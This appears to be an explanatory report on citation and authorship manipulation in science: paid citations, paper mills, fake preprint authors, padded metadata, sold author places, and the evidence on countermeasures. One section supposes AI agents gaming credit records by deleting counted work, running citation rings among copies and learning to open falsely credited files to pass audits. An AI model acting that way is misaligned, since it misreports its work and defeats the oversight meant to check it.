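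A ResearchGate account that hosted many of the papers citing the first author linked to a website offering an "H-index & Citations Booster". The researchers contacted the seller, posing as their invented author. Over WhatsApp, the seller quoted $300 for 50 citations or $500 for 100. They paid $300 and listed ten of the invented author's papers to be cited, and the seller told them to expect delivery within 45 days. Four papers containing the citations appeared after 33 days and a fifth after 40. Four of the five discussed the politics of fake news but appeared in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. Two of the papers cited none of their bibliography entries in the text.

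This manipulation is certain because the researchers paid for it themselves. The evidence against other apparent customers is weaker. In the journal that had supplied most of the citations, the researchers found 11 authors who received similar blocks of references from several papers, which suggests that the seller fills orders in bulk.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose a concentration index for wider screening, defined as the largest number n such that n papers each cite a researcher at least n times. The five suspicious authors scored between 23 and 45, while the highest score among 900 randomly chosen profiles was 25. Very successful researchers can also score above 40, so the team multiplies the index by the share of the researcher's citations that come from those n papers. No Nobel laureate in a separate database of over 200 million papers scored above 2 on this adjusted index, whereas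 four scientists involved in public scandals all scored above 5, as did several hundred others. The team presents a high score only as a warning sign.

*Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* (Richardson, 2025) describes an offer of 100 citations for $300, which Richardson came across in a WhatsApp group in April 2025. The advertisement linked to the profile of an apparent client, whose citations had risen from 135 in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024. Some came from journals of major publishers. Many others came from two journals that Richardson calls plainly fake, which hosted 181 and 204 distinct articles. One article was dated 2015 but discussed ChatGPT, which came out in 2022. Another, on the design of concrete foundations, had 25 references, ten of them to literary criticism by a single author.

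Google Scholar had found the articles through PhilPapers, a philosophy index, which removed them after Richardson's post. Richardson estimates that the operation served dozens of clients, if not hundreds, but stresses that this figure is very rough. Richardson did not buy anything, so the evidence for a sale is the advertisement, the client's profile and the state of the journals.

### Papers that may come with citations included

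Paper mills are businesses that sell researchers fabricated manuscripts or places in their author lists. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, and colleagues suspect that the mills also supply citations. They examined 33,159 papers published between 2012 and 2023 in 20 high-impact journals of molecular cancer research. *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大* (许, 2026) reports that a language model flagged 4,085 of the papers, or 12.3%, as likely products of a mill. Only one of the journals had no flagged papers.

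The flagged papers tended to cite one another. In two journals, *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*, they accounted for 57% of citations. The team estimates that the flagged papers raised the second journal's two-year citation rate, a measure similar to the impact factor, by 10% to 21% a year. The study appeared as a preprint in May 2026 and later in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026), the flagged papers gained 50–100% more citations than the others within one to three years of publication but had fewer readers.

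The strength of this evidence depends on how accurate the flags are. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* explains that the model flags papers whose titles and abstracts resemble those of retracted paper-mill papers. Adam Day, founder of the research-data company Clear Skies, points out that the model sometimes flags genuine papers. Barnett accepts this but argues that these errors would not change the overall trend in so large a sample.

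The study makes organised citing likely across the group, but it doesn't show that any particular paper or citation is fraudulent. Papers with similar abstracts are often on similar subjects, which could explain why they cite each other. The low readership is harder to explain, because a topic popular enough to attract the extra citations should have attracted extra readers too.

### Inventing the authors who cite

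A manipulator can invent authors instead of paying real ones. Preprint servers let people post papers before peer review, and several ask for little proof of identity. One person can therefore pose as a community of independent researchers.

Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes how Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, checked a new citation on Google Scholar and found a reworded copy of a preprint O'Brien had written with Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes. The copy listed six nonexistent authors, three of them with the real authors' affiliations. It cited many irrelevant works, and one researcher in China benefited most from the citations.

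Liebel examined a conference paper by that researcher, which had 91 citations. Only four came from publications of the two main computing societies, and the rest from preprint servers. Fifteen of the citing papers were fakes on SSRN, a server owned by Elsevier, and Liebel quickly found the originals by searching for distinctive terms that a language model would be unlikely to change. The arXiv papers that supposedly cited the work did not mention it. Elsevier removed 11 of the 15 fakes for "confirmed plagiarism" and later took down the other four. The copying and the invented authors are well established, but nobody has publicly identified who uploaded the papers.

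In *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) collected 2,988 papers from five accounts suspected of supplying citations and found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. They think about 1,000 of the papers served to boost citations and the rest made the accounts look credible. One author received 224 of their 436 ResearchGate citations from such groups. Because of the site's design, the team could capture only about a quarter of the references, so some lists that looked identical may differ in the references they could not see. Even so, such groups were much rarer in a collection of almost 35,000 physics papers, which contained only 309, most of them very small or with few shared references.

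### References that are not in the paper

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, discovered a way to manipulate citation counts without changing the citing paper. In 2022 he noticed a study that had 107 citations less than two months after publication, according to a counter that draws on the Dimensions database. It had only 62 downloads, and Google Scholar, which usually gives the highest counts, showed one citation.

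Google Scholar and Dimensions showed different citation counts because they get references from different sources, Retraction Watch reports. Google Scholar extracts them from the text of the papers, while Dimensions uses metadata that publishers send to Crossref, an organisation that registers scholarly publications. The metadata files contained references that appeared nowhere in the papers. Crossref accepts these files automatically without comparing them with the papers, and publishers can resubmit them even long after publication.

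Cabanac and colleagues found 5,978 such references in three journals from one Indian publisher, about 9% of the 65,836 they examined. Two researchers benefited most, with 3,103 and 1,564 extra citations. The files also lacked 36,939 references that the papers did contain, depriving many authors of credit they had earned. Anyone can confirm the additions by comparing a file with its paper. It is less certain that someone inserted them on purpose, and the report does not identify who was responsible or rule out a technical fault. It would be strange for a fault to favour two people so heavily, but the publisher did not reply to questions.

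### The innocent beneficiary

The researcher cited most in the fake SSRN papers denies any part in them. The researcher reports noticing unusual citations in November 2025, closing the Google Scholar profile and asking the servers to remove the papers. The researcher suspects an impersonator with the same name. A second researcher, at the University of Sydney, who was also cited frequently in the first fake paper, gave a similar answer and told Baltes to ask SSRN which account had uploaded that paper.

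Neither denial proves innocence, because a guilty person might say and do the same. But benefiting from a fake paper is weak evidence of guilt. O'Brien gained a citation from the fake too, which is how the scheme came to light. Erdoğan and colleagues write that "presence alone does not prove involvement." They believe that suppliers add unrelated authors to their reference lists to make the pattern look natural, so a list that serves one customer may also credit a dozen authors who had no part in the scheme. Their own study began after one of them found a paper on Google Scholar that falsely named them as a co-author.

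Liebel warns that someone could also automate fake citations to a colleague to discredit them. This would not cost much, since Richardson's seller charged only $3 per citation. The seller that Ibrahim and colleagues dealt with took an order from a fictitious person, so it would presumably also take one in a rival's name.

Citation counts can be inflated without any manipulation. Downloads from a biodiversity database automatically generate records that cite the sources of the data. If Mohasel Arjomandi had counted those records as ordinary citing papers, they would have made up 99.8% of the 2020 citations used to calculate the impact factor of *Zootaxa*, a journal of animal classification, and raised that impact factor above 600.

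Connecting a false record to a person requires evidence from outside the citation data, such as a payment, a message or the login details of the account that uploaded the papers. The platforms hold some of this evidence, so the Sydney researcher's request to SSRN was sensible. A database can remove false citations without knowing who was behind them, but punishing the person credited requires evidence that they were responsible.

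### Weaknesses that agents' records could share

Crossref's files are summaries of papers, and databases counted the citations in them without checking the papers themselves. A system that pays agents according to a task report, or a list of "sources used" attached to an output, would have the same weakness if nobody compared the report with the work. Software can easily make that comparison, but only while the work still exists. An agent that can delete its files after the system has counted them could keep the credit, just as a user can delete a preprint and keep the citations.

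Citation rings would be much cheaper for agents than for people. A person who buys citations pays $3 to $6 for each one and may wait more than a month. Twenty copies of an agent that each credit the other 19 would produce 380 attribution entries in one round, without a broker. Identical reference lists would also be weaker evidence of collusion among agents than among scientists, because copies of one model may honestly choose the same sources.

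The gap between citations and downloads exposed the hidden references because nobody had inflated the downloads too. The same check might not work for long on agents, which can open a file as easily as cite it. If auditors compared credit with use, an agent trained against the audit could learn to open each file it falsely credited.

Missing data can also hide manipulation. If a donor journal's publisher doesn't deposit its references, the recipient journal looks clean in open data. Agents with different owners will probably keep separate logs, and if one owner withholds its log, favours between its agents and other owners' agents could be hidden in the same way.

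## How have authorship and contribution statements been manipulated?

Credit for a citation goes to everyone listed as an author of the cited paper. Someone falsely listed earns credit for as long as other people cite the paper, even if every citation is honest. The authors write the list themselves, and the journal can rarely check who did the work.

An author list gives names, an order and usually each person's employer. It leaves out what each person did, what share of the work that was, and who else helped. The order is only a hint about contributions, because its meaning varies by field. In many laboratory sciences the first author did most of the work and the last one runs the laboratory, while mathematicians usually list themselves alphabetically.

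Anyone who turns an author list into numerical credit needs a rule for assigning it. *Harmonic Allocation of Authorship Credit* describes two common rules. Full counting credits each co-author with the whole paper, and fractional counting divides one paper equally among them. The article recommends harmonic counting instead, which gives authors weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, in the order they are listed, and scales the weights to add up to 1. Three authors then get about 55%, 27% and 18% of the credit.

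The rule for assigning credit affects which manipulations benefit authors. Under full counting, each author gets credit for a whole paper, so five authors lose nothing by adding a sixth name, and the total credit rises from five papers' worth to six. Under fractional counting, authors split the credit for one paper equally, so a sixth name cuts each share from 20% to 16.7%. This gives the five a reason to refuse to add a name as a favour, but also a reason to leave out someone who earned a place. Harmonic counting gives authors a reason to dispute the order of names, since the first of three authors gets three times as much credit as the last.

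### Who counts as an author

Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which requires every author to meet four conditions:

1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to the acquisition, analysis or interpretation of data;
2. drafting the article, or revising it for important intellectual content;
3. approval of the final version;
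4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

Salonen, Åhlberg and colleagues go through the conditions for authorship one by one in their veterinary article *CT measurement of prostate volume using OsiriX® viewer is reliable*. Two of the four authors acquired the data, and all four accept accountability for the whole work.

*International Committee of Medical Journal Editors definition of authorship*, an older version of the committee's rules, set three conditions for authorship and ruled out people who only raised funds, collected data or provided general supervision of the group. Because an author must meet every condition, a lead author could disqualify the colleague who ran the experiments by not sending them the draft. The committee now asks that everyone who meets the first condition get a chance to meet the others.

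Many scientists disagree about what merits authorship. Patience, Galli and colleagues (2019), in *Intellectual contributions meriting authorship*, asked close to 6,000 highly cited authors which of 25 research activities deserve it. Answers varied widely, even among people with the same discipline, experience and region. Most would grant authorship for drafting the manuscript, analysing data or proposing ideas, but thousands also valued supervision and comments on the manuscript. Some author listings that break the ICMJE rules therefore result from honest disagreement.

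The Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, describes what each author did and leaves it to others to decide who qualifies as an author. Its 14 roles are conceptualisation, methodology, software, validation, formal analysis, investigation, resources, data curation, writing the original draft, reviewing and editing, visualisation, supervision, project administration and funding acquisition. *Associations between visceral adipose and renal artery calcification*, by Bajwa, Criqui and colleagues, lists six roles for the first author and one for another author. At least six people share the role of writing the original draft. That may well be accurate, but a reader can't tell whether they wrote equal parts or one of them wrote nearly everything. CRediT lets authors mark a role as lead, equal or supporting, but doesn't require it.

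Both systems produce more detailed declared records. An author who would lie about deserving a place can also lie about having analysed the data.

### Gifts, ghosts and pressure

In gift authorship, a paper's authors list someone whose contribution did not justify authorship. They may do this to repay a favour or to put a famous name on the paper. Lichtman (2023), in *Inappropriate Journal Authorship*, describes collecting papers with more authors than patients, usually on small clinical trials, and single-case reports with ten or more authors.

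*Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* pools six surveys in which 2,758 researchers judged their co-authors on a paper. On average, 26% thought that at least one co-author had not contributed enough to deserve authorship. The surveys gave no definition of authorship, three of the six covered radiology, and five mainly asked first authors. First authors usually know a project well, but they may undervalue work they didn't see.

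Ghost authorship is the omission of someone who qualifies as an author. A drug company might pay a writer to draft an article that academics then publish under their own names, so readers don't learn how much the company shaped it. That writer is content to be left off, but in other cases a research group drops a junior member who has moved to another job and would like the credit. Omissions are harder to detect than gift authorship because the author list contains no suspicious name to ask about.

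In coerced authorship, a senior person, such as a head of department who did very little of the work, uses rank to get onto a paper's author list. The published list looks the same as it would after gift authorship, but the junior authors had no real choice. They could report it, but they may depend on the head for their next job. Having every author sign a declaration doesn't help much, since the head can also pressure them into signing. Patience and colleagues think contribution statements have failed to prevent coercion and padded publication records, because author lists have kept growing. That is weak evidence, as research teams may have grown too.

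### Authorship for sale

Gift and coerced authorship depend on people who know each other, whereas paper mills sell authorship to strangers. The real writer usually stays off the author list, so a sold paper can credit people who did not contribute and omit the person who wrote it.

Authorship may be sold before a paper is written. *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021, since revised) examines "International Publisher" LLC, a Russian company whose website listed 2,376 papers in mid-March 2022, each with one to five author places for sale. The study found that the company had manuscripts written only after it had sold some of their author places. The asking prices for about 2,000 papers offered over nearly three years totaled $6.5 million.

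*BuyTheBy* (2026) is a dataset of 18,710 advertisements from seven paper mills, with 51,812 dated prices, covering March 2020 to April 2026. The median price of a first-author place was nearly $800, and prices ranged from $57 to more than $5,600, according to Research Information's *Paper mills expose global market for authorship fraud, Nature analysis finds*.

In *Opening Pandora's box*, Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026) investigated whether papers with author positions advertised for sale were published at conferences of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes about 350,000 conference papers a year. Kunešová explains in INFO.zcu's *Unscrupulous practices of paper mills* that the team searched social media for phrases used to sell author positions. A typical offer gives the paper's title, the position for sale (such as third author out of six)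 and the price.

The team collected 4,407 different titles from more than 200 channels on services such as Telegram, WhatsApp and Facebook. It then searched IEEE's conference proceedings for them, using partly automated matching and human judgment, and counted only exact or nearly exact matches. The first version of the study, from April 2026, reported 1,720 papers in 286 proceedings. The revised version reports 2,062 papers, or 47% of the advertised titles, in 366 proceedings. These papers made up as much as 23.51% of a single conference.

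Conference titles tend to be long and specific, so few of the matches are likely to be coincidences. But a match shows only that someone offered places on the paper. It does not show which authors paid, or rule out that some of them did real work. Other signs point to sales. The study's co-author Yagmur Ozturk told Berroir (2026), in *Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés*, that the listed authors come from different countries or institutions and have never worked together on anything else. Li Huiyu reported in *China Science Daily* in August 2026 that up to 73% of all papers at some IEEE conferences had exactly six authors. Abalkina suspects that IEEE's web pages have an implicit limit on the number of names, and that nobody wants to pay for seventh place.

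IEEE has since retracted 1,622 of the 2,062 papers. In its notices for the largest batch, IEEE says the papers may have been sold, according to Wang Fang's November report in the same newspaper. The retractions support the study but are not fully independent evidence, because IEEE began its review after receiving the team's findings.

The true number of sold papers is probably higher, because sellers often delete advertisements after a few weeks or months and the team searched only for offers in English. The 2,345 titles without a match may have appeared elsewhere, under new titles, or not at all. Still, the problem is concentrated in certain conferences. The roughly 1,400 papers that IEEE retracted in October 2026 were less than 0.06% of its conference papers over six years, according to Research Information's *IEEE retracts approximately 1,400 papers following integrity review*.

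Ozturk attributes this concentration partly to how IEEE runs its conferences. Local organisers often handle submissions and peer review, and IEEE receives only the finished papers. Databases such as Scopus then index the proceedings, and in some countries jobs and funding depend directly on the number of indexed publications. About 93% of the matched papers had a co-author in India, and 22% had one from a single Indian university that requires publications for a doctorate. A first-author place cost between $43 and $400, and a last-author place between $11 and $200.

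Sellers of authorship barely hide what they do. Some websites let customers choose a conference date and browse the available papers, and some sellers offer discounts for several papers at once. Novaator, the science desk of the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, tested how easily a stranger could buy a place as an author. Its journalists contacted seven sellers on WhatsApp, posing as a fictional computer scientist. Five replied within half an hour, and the most expensive offer was $800, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills offered research paper authorship for up to $800* (2026). A follow-up article a month later put the cost of securing authorship at "20 days and 800 US dollars", but the first article describes only offers, so it is unclear whether anyone paid.

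Some sellers of authorship send unsolicited offers. Richard Fateman, a computer scientist who retired from the University of California, Berkeley, 18 years ago, received an email in August 2026 offering him co-authorship if he paid part of the publication costs. Retraction Watch's *A company named Springer that isn't the publisher is offering authorship* (2026) identifies the sender as "Springer Journals Online", which has no connection with the publisher Springer.

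Changes to the author list while a journal is handling a paper may be a sign that authorship was sold. Retraction Watch's *Computing journal retracts 13 papers, including four from past EIC* (2026) reports that an Elsevier journal, *Computers in Biology and Medicine*, retracted 13 papers in October 2026 for suspicious changes in authorship and irrelevant citations, among other problems. Four were by a former editor-in-chief. Late changes can be innocent, for example when a reviewer asks for an analysis that requires a new collaborator. If the mill fills every author place before submission, the journal sees no changes.

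Buyers of authorship often have little to fear even after they are exposed. *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, 2026) followed 278 authors from a network exposed in 2022 and found that more than 90% continued to publish.

### Why retractions undercount authorship fraud

Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology, compiled nearly 15,000 retraction records in computer science. Direct authorship misconduct accounted for less than 2% of them, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026). A notice can give several reasons, and about seven in ten cited problems with peer review.

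The 2% figure counts only the cases publishers could prove. A sale usually takes place in private messages and leaves no clear trace in the published paper. An editor who suspects a sale but can prove that the peer review was fake will naturally cite the peer review. Less than 2% of 15,000 is fewer than 300 cases over many years, whereas IEEE retracted 1,417 papers in a single batch as possibly sold. Most of those papers had been public for some time, and the possible sales came to light because somebody had saved the advertisements.

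### Asking authors the same question twice

Contribution statements can also be wrong when nobody is cheating. In *Reliability of disclosure forms of authors' contributions*, Ilakovac, Fišter and colleagues studied 919 authors of 201 articles submitted to a general medical journal. They first sent a form listing 11 possible contributions to each article's corresponding author, who deals with the journal. Four to six weeks later, they sent the same form to every author, including the corresponding author.

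More than two thirds of the corresponding authors changed at least one answer. That sounds worse than it is, because small errors add up over a long form. If each of 11 answers has an independent 10% chance of changing, the chance that at least one changes is

1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 69%

Individual answers can therefore be fairly stable even though most complete forms are not. If every conflict between two accounts triggered an audit, most corresponding authors in this study could have faced one, even if they were all honest.

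The design of the form has a large effect too. *In the Eye of the Beholder* describes a randomised trial in which the researchers sent three different forms to 1,462 authors of 332 manuscripts at the *Croatian Medical Journal*. *Author contributions to ecological publications* gives results for forms of these three types at that journal:

| Type of form | Authors who appeared not to qualify | Articles with at least one such author |
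|---|---|---|
| Broad categories of contribution | 63% | 69% |
| Open-ended question | 55% | 83% |
| Checklist matching the ICMJE criteria | 19% | 33% |

The authors who received the checklist probably hadn't done so much more. The checklist showed them which contributions the journal wanted, and they may have ticked those boxes to satisfy the journal. Or it may have reminded them of real work they would otherwise have left out, in which case the other two forms wrongly disqualified some authors. Without an independent record of the work, the answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

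Getting every author to fill in a form is easier than ensuring that the forms are accurate. In *A simple form could prevent authorship issues in Cochrane manuscripts*, Fonnes, Andresen and colleagues (2024) received 276 of the 277 forms or replies they expected from authors on 44 manuscripts.

### Why honest people claim too much

People tend to overestimate their own share of joint work, so their estimates add up to more than 100%. Random errors would sometimes favour an author and sometimes a colleague.

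In a classic study, the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly (1979) asked each spouse in 37 married couples to mark on a line how the two of them divided responsibility for 20 household activities. In 27 of the couples, the spouses' estimates of their own shares added up to more than 100%. Spouses also gave more examples of their own contributions than of their partner's. They tended to overclaim responsibility even for bad activities, such as causing arguments, which is hard to explain by vanity.

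Memory explains it better. People are present for all of their own work, including the false starts, but see only part of what others do. Suppose that n people contribute equally, and each remembers all of their own work but only half of everyone else's. Each honestly claims a share of

1 / (1 + (n − 1)/2) = 2 / (n + 1)

and the claims add up to 2n/(n + 1). Two people each claim two thirds, for a total of 133%. Six people each claim 29% instead of 17%, for a total of 171%. In a very large team the total approaches 200%.

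Members of real teams also overclaim credit. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley (2016) studied academic co-authors and groups of business students, and found that overclaiming increased with group size but shrank when people explicitly considered what each of the others had done. However, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) found that after such an exercise, the members who had contributed the most were less satisfied and less interested in working with the group again.

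Estimating credit separately for each part of a project doesn't necessarily lower the share a person claims. In a case study in *Authorship Matrix*, a graduate student says he did most of the work and should get at least 50% of the credit. When his supervisor asks for separate estimates, he claims 30% for ideas, 80% for work, 60% for writing and 10% for stewardship, meaning responsibility for the paper as a whole. The weighted total is 52.5%. He may well be right, since he did most of the fieldwork, but his own estimates can't prove it, and the total also depends on the weights someone chose for the four parts.

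If a manager scales everyone's claims down so that they add up to 100%, the people who overestimate most benefit. If two people did equal work and one claims 50% while the other claims 75%, scaling gives them 40% and 60%. Someone who notices this has a reason to exaggerate, and the record doesn't show whether an inflated claim was deliberate or due to bad memory. The impartial rules of de Clippel and colleagues remove that reason because people never report their own share. The rules still rely on each person's view of the others, and people can only give credit for work they noticed.

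## Which countermeasures in science have worked, and how do we know?

Publishers, databases and governments have tried many remedies for these manipulations. A remedy has worked if it reduced manipulation, didn't merely shift it to another method or journal, and did little harm to honest researchers. Hardly anyone has tested a remedy against all three criteria.

The most convincing studies compare people who faced a new rule with similar people who did not. A before-and-after comparison alone is weaker, because manipulation may have changed even without the rule. Publishers and databases often report only how many cases they caught, and that number rises both when there is more cheating and when someone looks harder for it.

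### Changing what counts towards the score

The simplest remedy is to stop counting the citations that are easiest to inflate. If a share s of the citations in a journal's impact factor comes from the journal itself, excluding them multiplies the impact factor by 1 − s. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists 16 journals with excessive self-citation, at rates between 49% and 92%. *Media Education*, at 92%, would keep 8% of its impact factor.

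Excluding self-citations is certain to remove the gain from them, and it doesn't require accusing anyone. But it disadvantages honest researchers and journals in small fields, who may have few others to cite.

Even when self-citations are excluded, journals can still raise their impact factors through citations from other journals. Heneberg (2016), in *From excessive journal self-cites to citation stacking*, described three Romanian physics journals with low to moderate self-citation that together supplied between 56% and 65% of the citations that counted towards each one's impact factor. Clarivate's 2025 list also includes two pairs of journals involved in citation stacking. In one pair, *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31% of the citations in the impact factor of the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*, and excluding self-citations would remove none of them.

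Clarivate changed the formula a second time in 2025, when it stopped counting citations to and from retracted papers (Information Today Europe, *Clarivate will stop counting citations to retracted articles in JIF*, 2025). The change affected 1% of journals, and none of them lost its impact factor (Retraction Watch, 2025). The likely reason, which Web of Science editor-in-chief Nandita Quaderi gave in a July 2026 interview with *China Science Daily*, is that only 0.04% of the database's content has been retracted. The rule has no effect on a fake paper's citations until a journal retracts the paper. It also slightly rewards journals for not retracting fake papers, since they keep the citations.

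Fractional counting, which splits the credit for a paper among its authors, is better supported as a measurement. *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century* (Fanelli and Larivière, 2016) examined the early careers of more than 40,000 scientists. Papers per scientist had risen, but after adjusting for co-authorship the rate had not risen overall and had mostly declined. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) found that the h-index had become a worse guide to who wins scientific awards, and that splitting citations among co-authors reduced the problem.

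Neither study covered people whose pay depended on fractional counts. Scientists had no reason to game a measure that nobody used to judge them. If universities adopted the measure, authors would also have a reason to leave out colleagues.

### Withholding a journal's impact factor

Clarivate goes further with the journals on its annual list and publishes no impact factor for them. The figures below come from Retraction Watch's reports in 2024 and 2025 and, for 2026, from Quaderi's interview.

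| Year | Journals that lost their impact factor |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 33 |
| 2021 | 10 |
| 2022 | 3 |
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 17 |
| 2025 | 20 |
| 2026 | 8 |

The drop after 2020 and the rise in 2024 are not reliable signs of success or failure. Clarivate added 7,200 journals to its reports in 2024, which explains part of the rise. A stricter or looser threshold would also change the count, even if no journal changed its behaviour.

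A better test is to track how journals behave after Clarivate suppresses their metrics, but a simple follow-up would be misleading. Clarivate restores a journal's metrics once the anomalous pattern has gone, so every restored journal has improved by definition. Journals are also suppressed after an extreme year, and many would look less extreme the next year without any penalty. A fair study would compare journals just over the threshold for suppression with journals just under it. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how much suppression itself changes behaviour.

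Individual cases suggest that publishers respond to the threat of losing a place in the database. Clarivate put a hold on indexing the large general journal *Heliyon* and lifted it after an internal audit and more than 650 retractions, according to Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions*. The hold probably prompted much of that work. Clarivate removed the medical journal *Cureus* from Web of Science after a hold over the quality of its articles. *Cureus* has since announced changes to its integrity checks and can reapply in October 2027. Neither case cleanly tests a remedy for citation manipulation, since the concerns about *Cureus*, at least, were about quality.

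These sanctions also harm honest authors. Someone with a sound paper in *Cureus* now has a paper in a delisted journal, and may have to explain that to a promotion committee. Clarivate tries to limit the damage by naming only the journals it removes. Quaderi said that 85% of the journals it re-evaluates are delisted and the rest pass. If Clarivate announced every review, about one journal in seven would get bad publicity and then pass. Clarivate both sets the standard and decides which journals meet it, so the 85% doesn't measure how accurate its decisions are.

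### Removing people from a prestigious list

Clarivate also publishes an annual list of Highly Cited Researchers. Universities benefit from having researchers on the list because the Shanghai ranking of universities counts them. Clarivate excludes candidates for reasons such as abnormal self-citation, citation within a small group, retractions for misconduct and implausibly large numbers of papers.

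Clarivate excluded 500 people from its Highly Cited Researchers list in 2022, 1,000 in 2023, more than 2,000 in 2024 and 2,400 in 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers*. The 2025 figure is large compared with the 6,868 people who made that year's list. But Clarivate applied its criteria more widely and consistently in 2025, so the increase is not evidence that cheating grew or that exclusion deters anyone. *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026), Clarivate's guide to the latest list, gives the number of people selected (6,802) but not the number excluded.

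Clarivate's treatment of mathematics is more informative. It dropped the category for two years and brought it back in 2025, with analysts now screening the field's highly cited papers before selecting anyone. Mathematicians cite relatively little and work in many small specialties, so a small group of colleagues who cite one another can push ordinary papers to the top of the citation rankings. The same citation threshold may therefore be easier to reach by collusion in mathematics than in a heavily cited field.

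Clarivate keeps its exact thresholds secret because publishing them might encourage gaming. It also declines requests to review individual cases. The secrecy makes cheating harder to plan, but a researcher excluded by mistake would struggle to find out why. Some honest researchers publish a great deal. Clarivate removed 432 potential awards for "hyper-prolific" publication in 2025, and nobody outside the company can check how many of those removals were deserved. Times Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list* (2025) reports that most of the researchers affected were based in China.

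### Comparing the record with the work

A more direct approach is to check each entry against the thing it describes. In the clearest example, Cabanac's team found references in publishers' files that weren't in the papers. A reference either appears in the paper or it doesn't, so the check produces few false accusations of error, though it can't show who made the change. It also helps honest authors by restoring references that a file has left out. No one has measured whether routine checks reduce false entries.

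Most screening is less certain because it looks for papers that resemble fakes. The language model that flagged papers in high-impact cancer journals had also run on a much larger sample, in a study that *The BMJ* published in January 2026. It flagged 261,245 of 2,647,471 cancer papers, or 9.87%. *The Universal Law of Academic Capital* (2026) treats this as a conservative lower bound on fraud, but that doesn't follow. The model classified 91% of papers correctly in tests. If its errors fell equally on genuine and fake papers, it would flag 9% of the genuine ones by mistake, and the true share of fakes would be only about 1%:

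0.91x + 0.09(1 − x) = 0.0987, so x ≈ 0.011

If the model flagged 4% of genuine papers and caught 87% of fakes, the true share of fakes would be about 7%. Because most papers are genuine, even a small rate of wrongly flagging them changes the estimate a lot.

The same problem affects a flag based on a paper's references. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) followed nearly 10.5 million biomedical papers from February 2024 to October 2026. Journals later retracted 0.035% of the papers that cited no retracted paper at the start, 0.27% of those that cited one, and 0.51% of those that cited two. A paper that cited any retracted work was 8.8 times as likely to be retracted as one that cited none.

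Retraction is rare overall, so journals retracted few of the flagged papers. About 219,000 papers carried the flag, and the published rates imply that roughly 680 of them were retracted, or one in 320. The flag also missed about five sixths of the 4,323 papers that journals retracted. Some of the association reflects which journals the papers appeared in, but among papers from the same journal and year, the odds of retraction were still about three times as high for flagged papers. An editor with a limited budget could sensibly use the flag to decide which papers to read first. Using it as grounds for a penalty would be indefensible, even allowing for the fakes that journals never retract.

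Some publishers screen manuscripts before publication, when a mistake harms an honest author less. The publisher Frontiers has a 66-person integrity unit that rejects around 40,000 manuscripts a year, more than a quarter of all submissions, according to the Swiss research magazine Horizons. Rejected authors can still submit their manuscripts elsewhere. Publishers now share information about suspicious manuscripts, such as simultaneous submissions, through the STM Integrity Hub, which should make it harder to move a fake from one publisher to another. We can't tell from the number of rejections alone whether it does, or how many of the 40,000 manuscripts were honest.

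### When the cheats are too numerous for the screen

A screen can also fail because of how it defines "abnormal". *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) simulated a system in which researchers gain reputation when others recognise their work. A colluding coalition of 5% of the authors gained an average advantage of 45 rank points over honest authors of the same quality.

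Screens that flagged only the most extreme 2% of authors cut the coalition's advantage over honest authors of the same quality to 34 points. They could not do much better because most of the colluders were outside that 2%, and the coalition's behaviour had shifted what looked normal. A hybrid screen with a limit on returned favours left the coalition 27 points below the honest authors.

The improved screen made its mistakes mostly on newcomers. Suppose an honest author returns a favour 20% of the time, and the limit is reached when half of an author's recognitions are mutual. The chance of an honest author reaching it is 5.8% with five recognitions, 3.3% with ten and only 0.3% with 20. A rule could therefore require more recognitions before anyone is screened, although a cheat could exploit the delay by starting again under a new name. The screen was tested in a simulation with invented authors,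 so the results support its logic but don't show how real researchers would respond.

In *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises*, Porter and McIntosh (2024) look for the pattern that Ozturk noticed in the IEEE papers, in which co-authors have no other work together. But honest researchers also work with people for the first time, and early in their careers most of their collaborations are like this.

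### Verifying authors

Identity checks can stop people from inventing authors. The check at arXiv kept out a fictitious scientist created by Ibrahim and colleagues, but three other sites accepted the scientist's papers, so the manipulation moved to those sites instead of stopping.

Checks are less useful after publication. Retraction Watch reports that the journal *Antibiotics* retracted a 2023 paper because it could not verify the identity, contribution or affiliations of several authors. By then, two other papers had cited it. Even a perfect identity check before publication would not stop the sale of authorship, because the buyers are real people using their real names.

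Some journals restrict changes to the author list after submission or require every author to approve them. These rules block one way of selling authorship, but they also block legitimate additions and don't affect places sold before submission. It is better to ask for an explanation of a late change and evidence of the new author's work, though there is no good before-and-after study of whether this reduces sales.

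### What happened after a network was exposed

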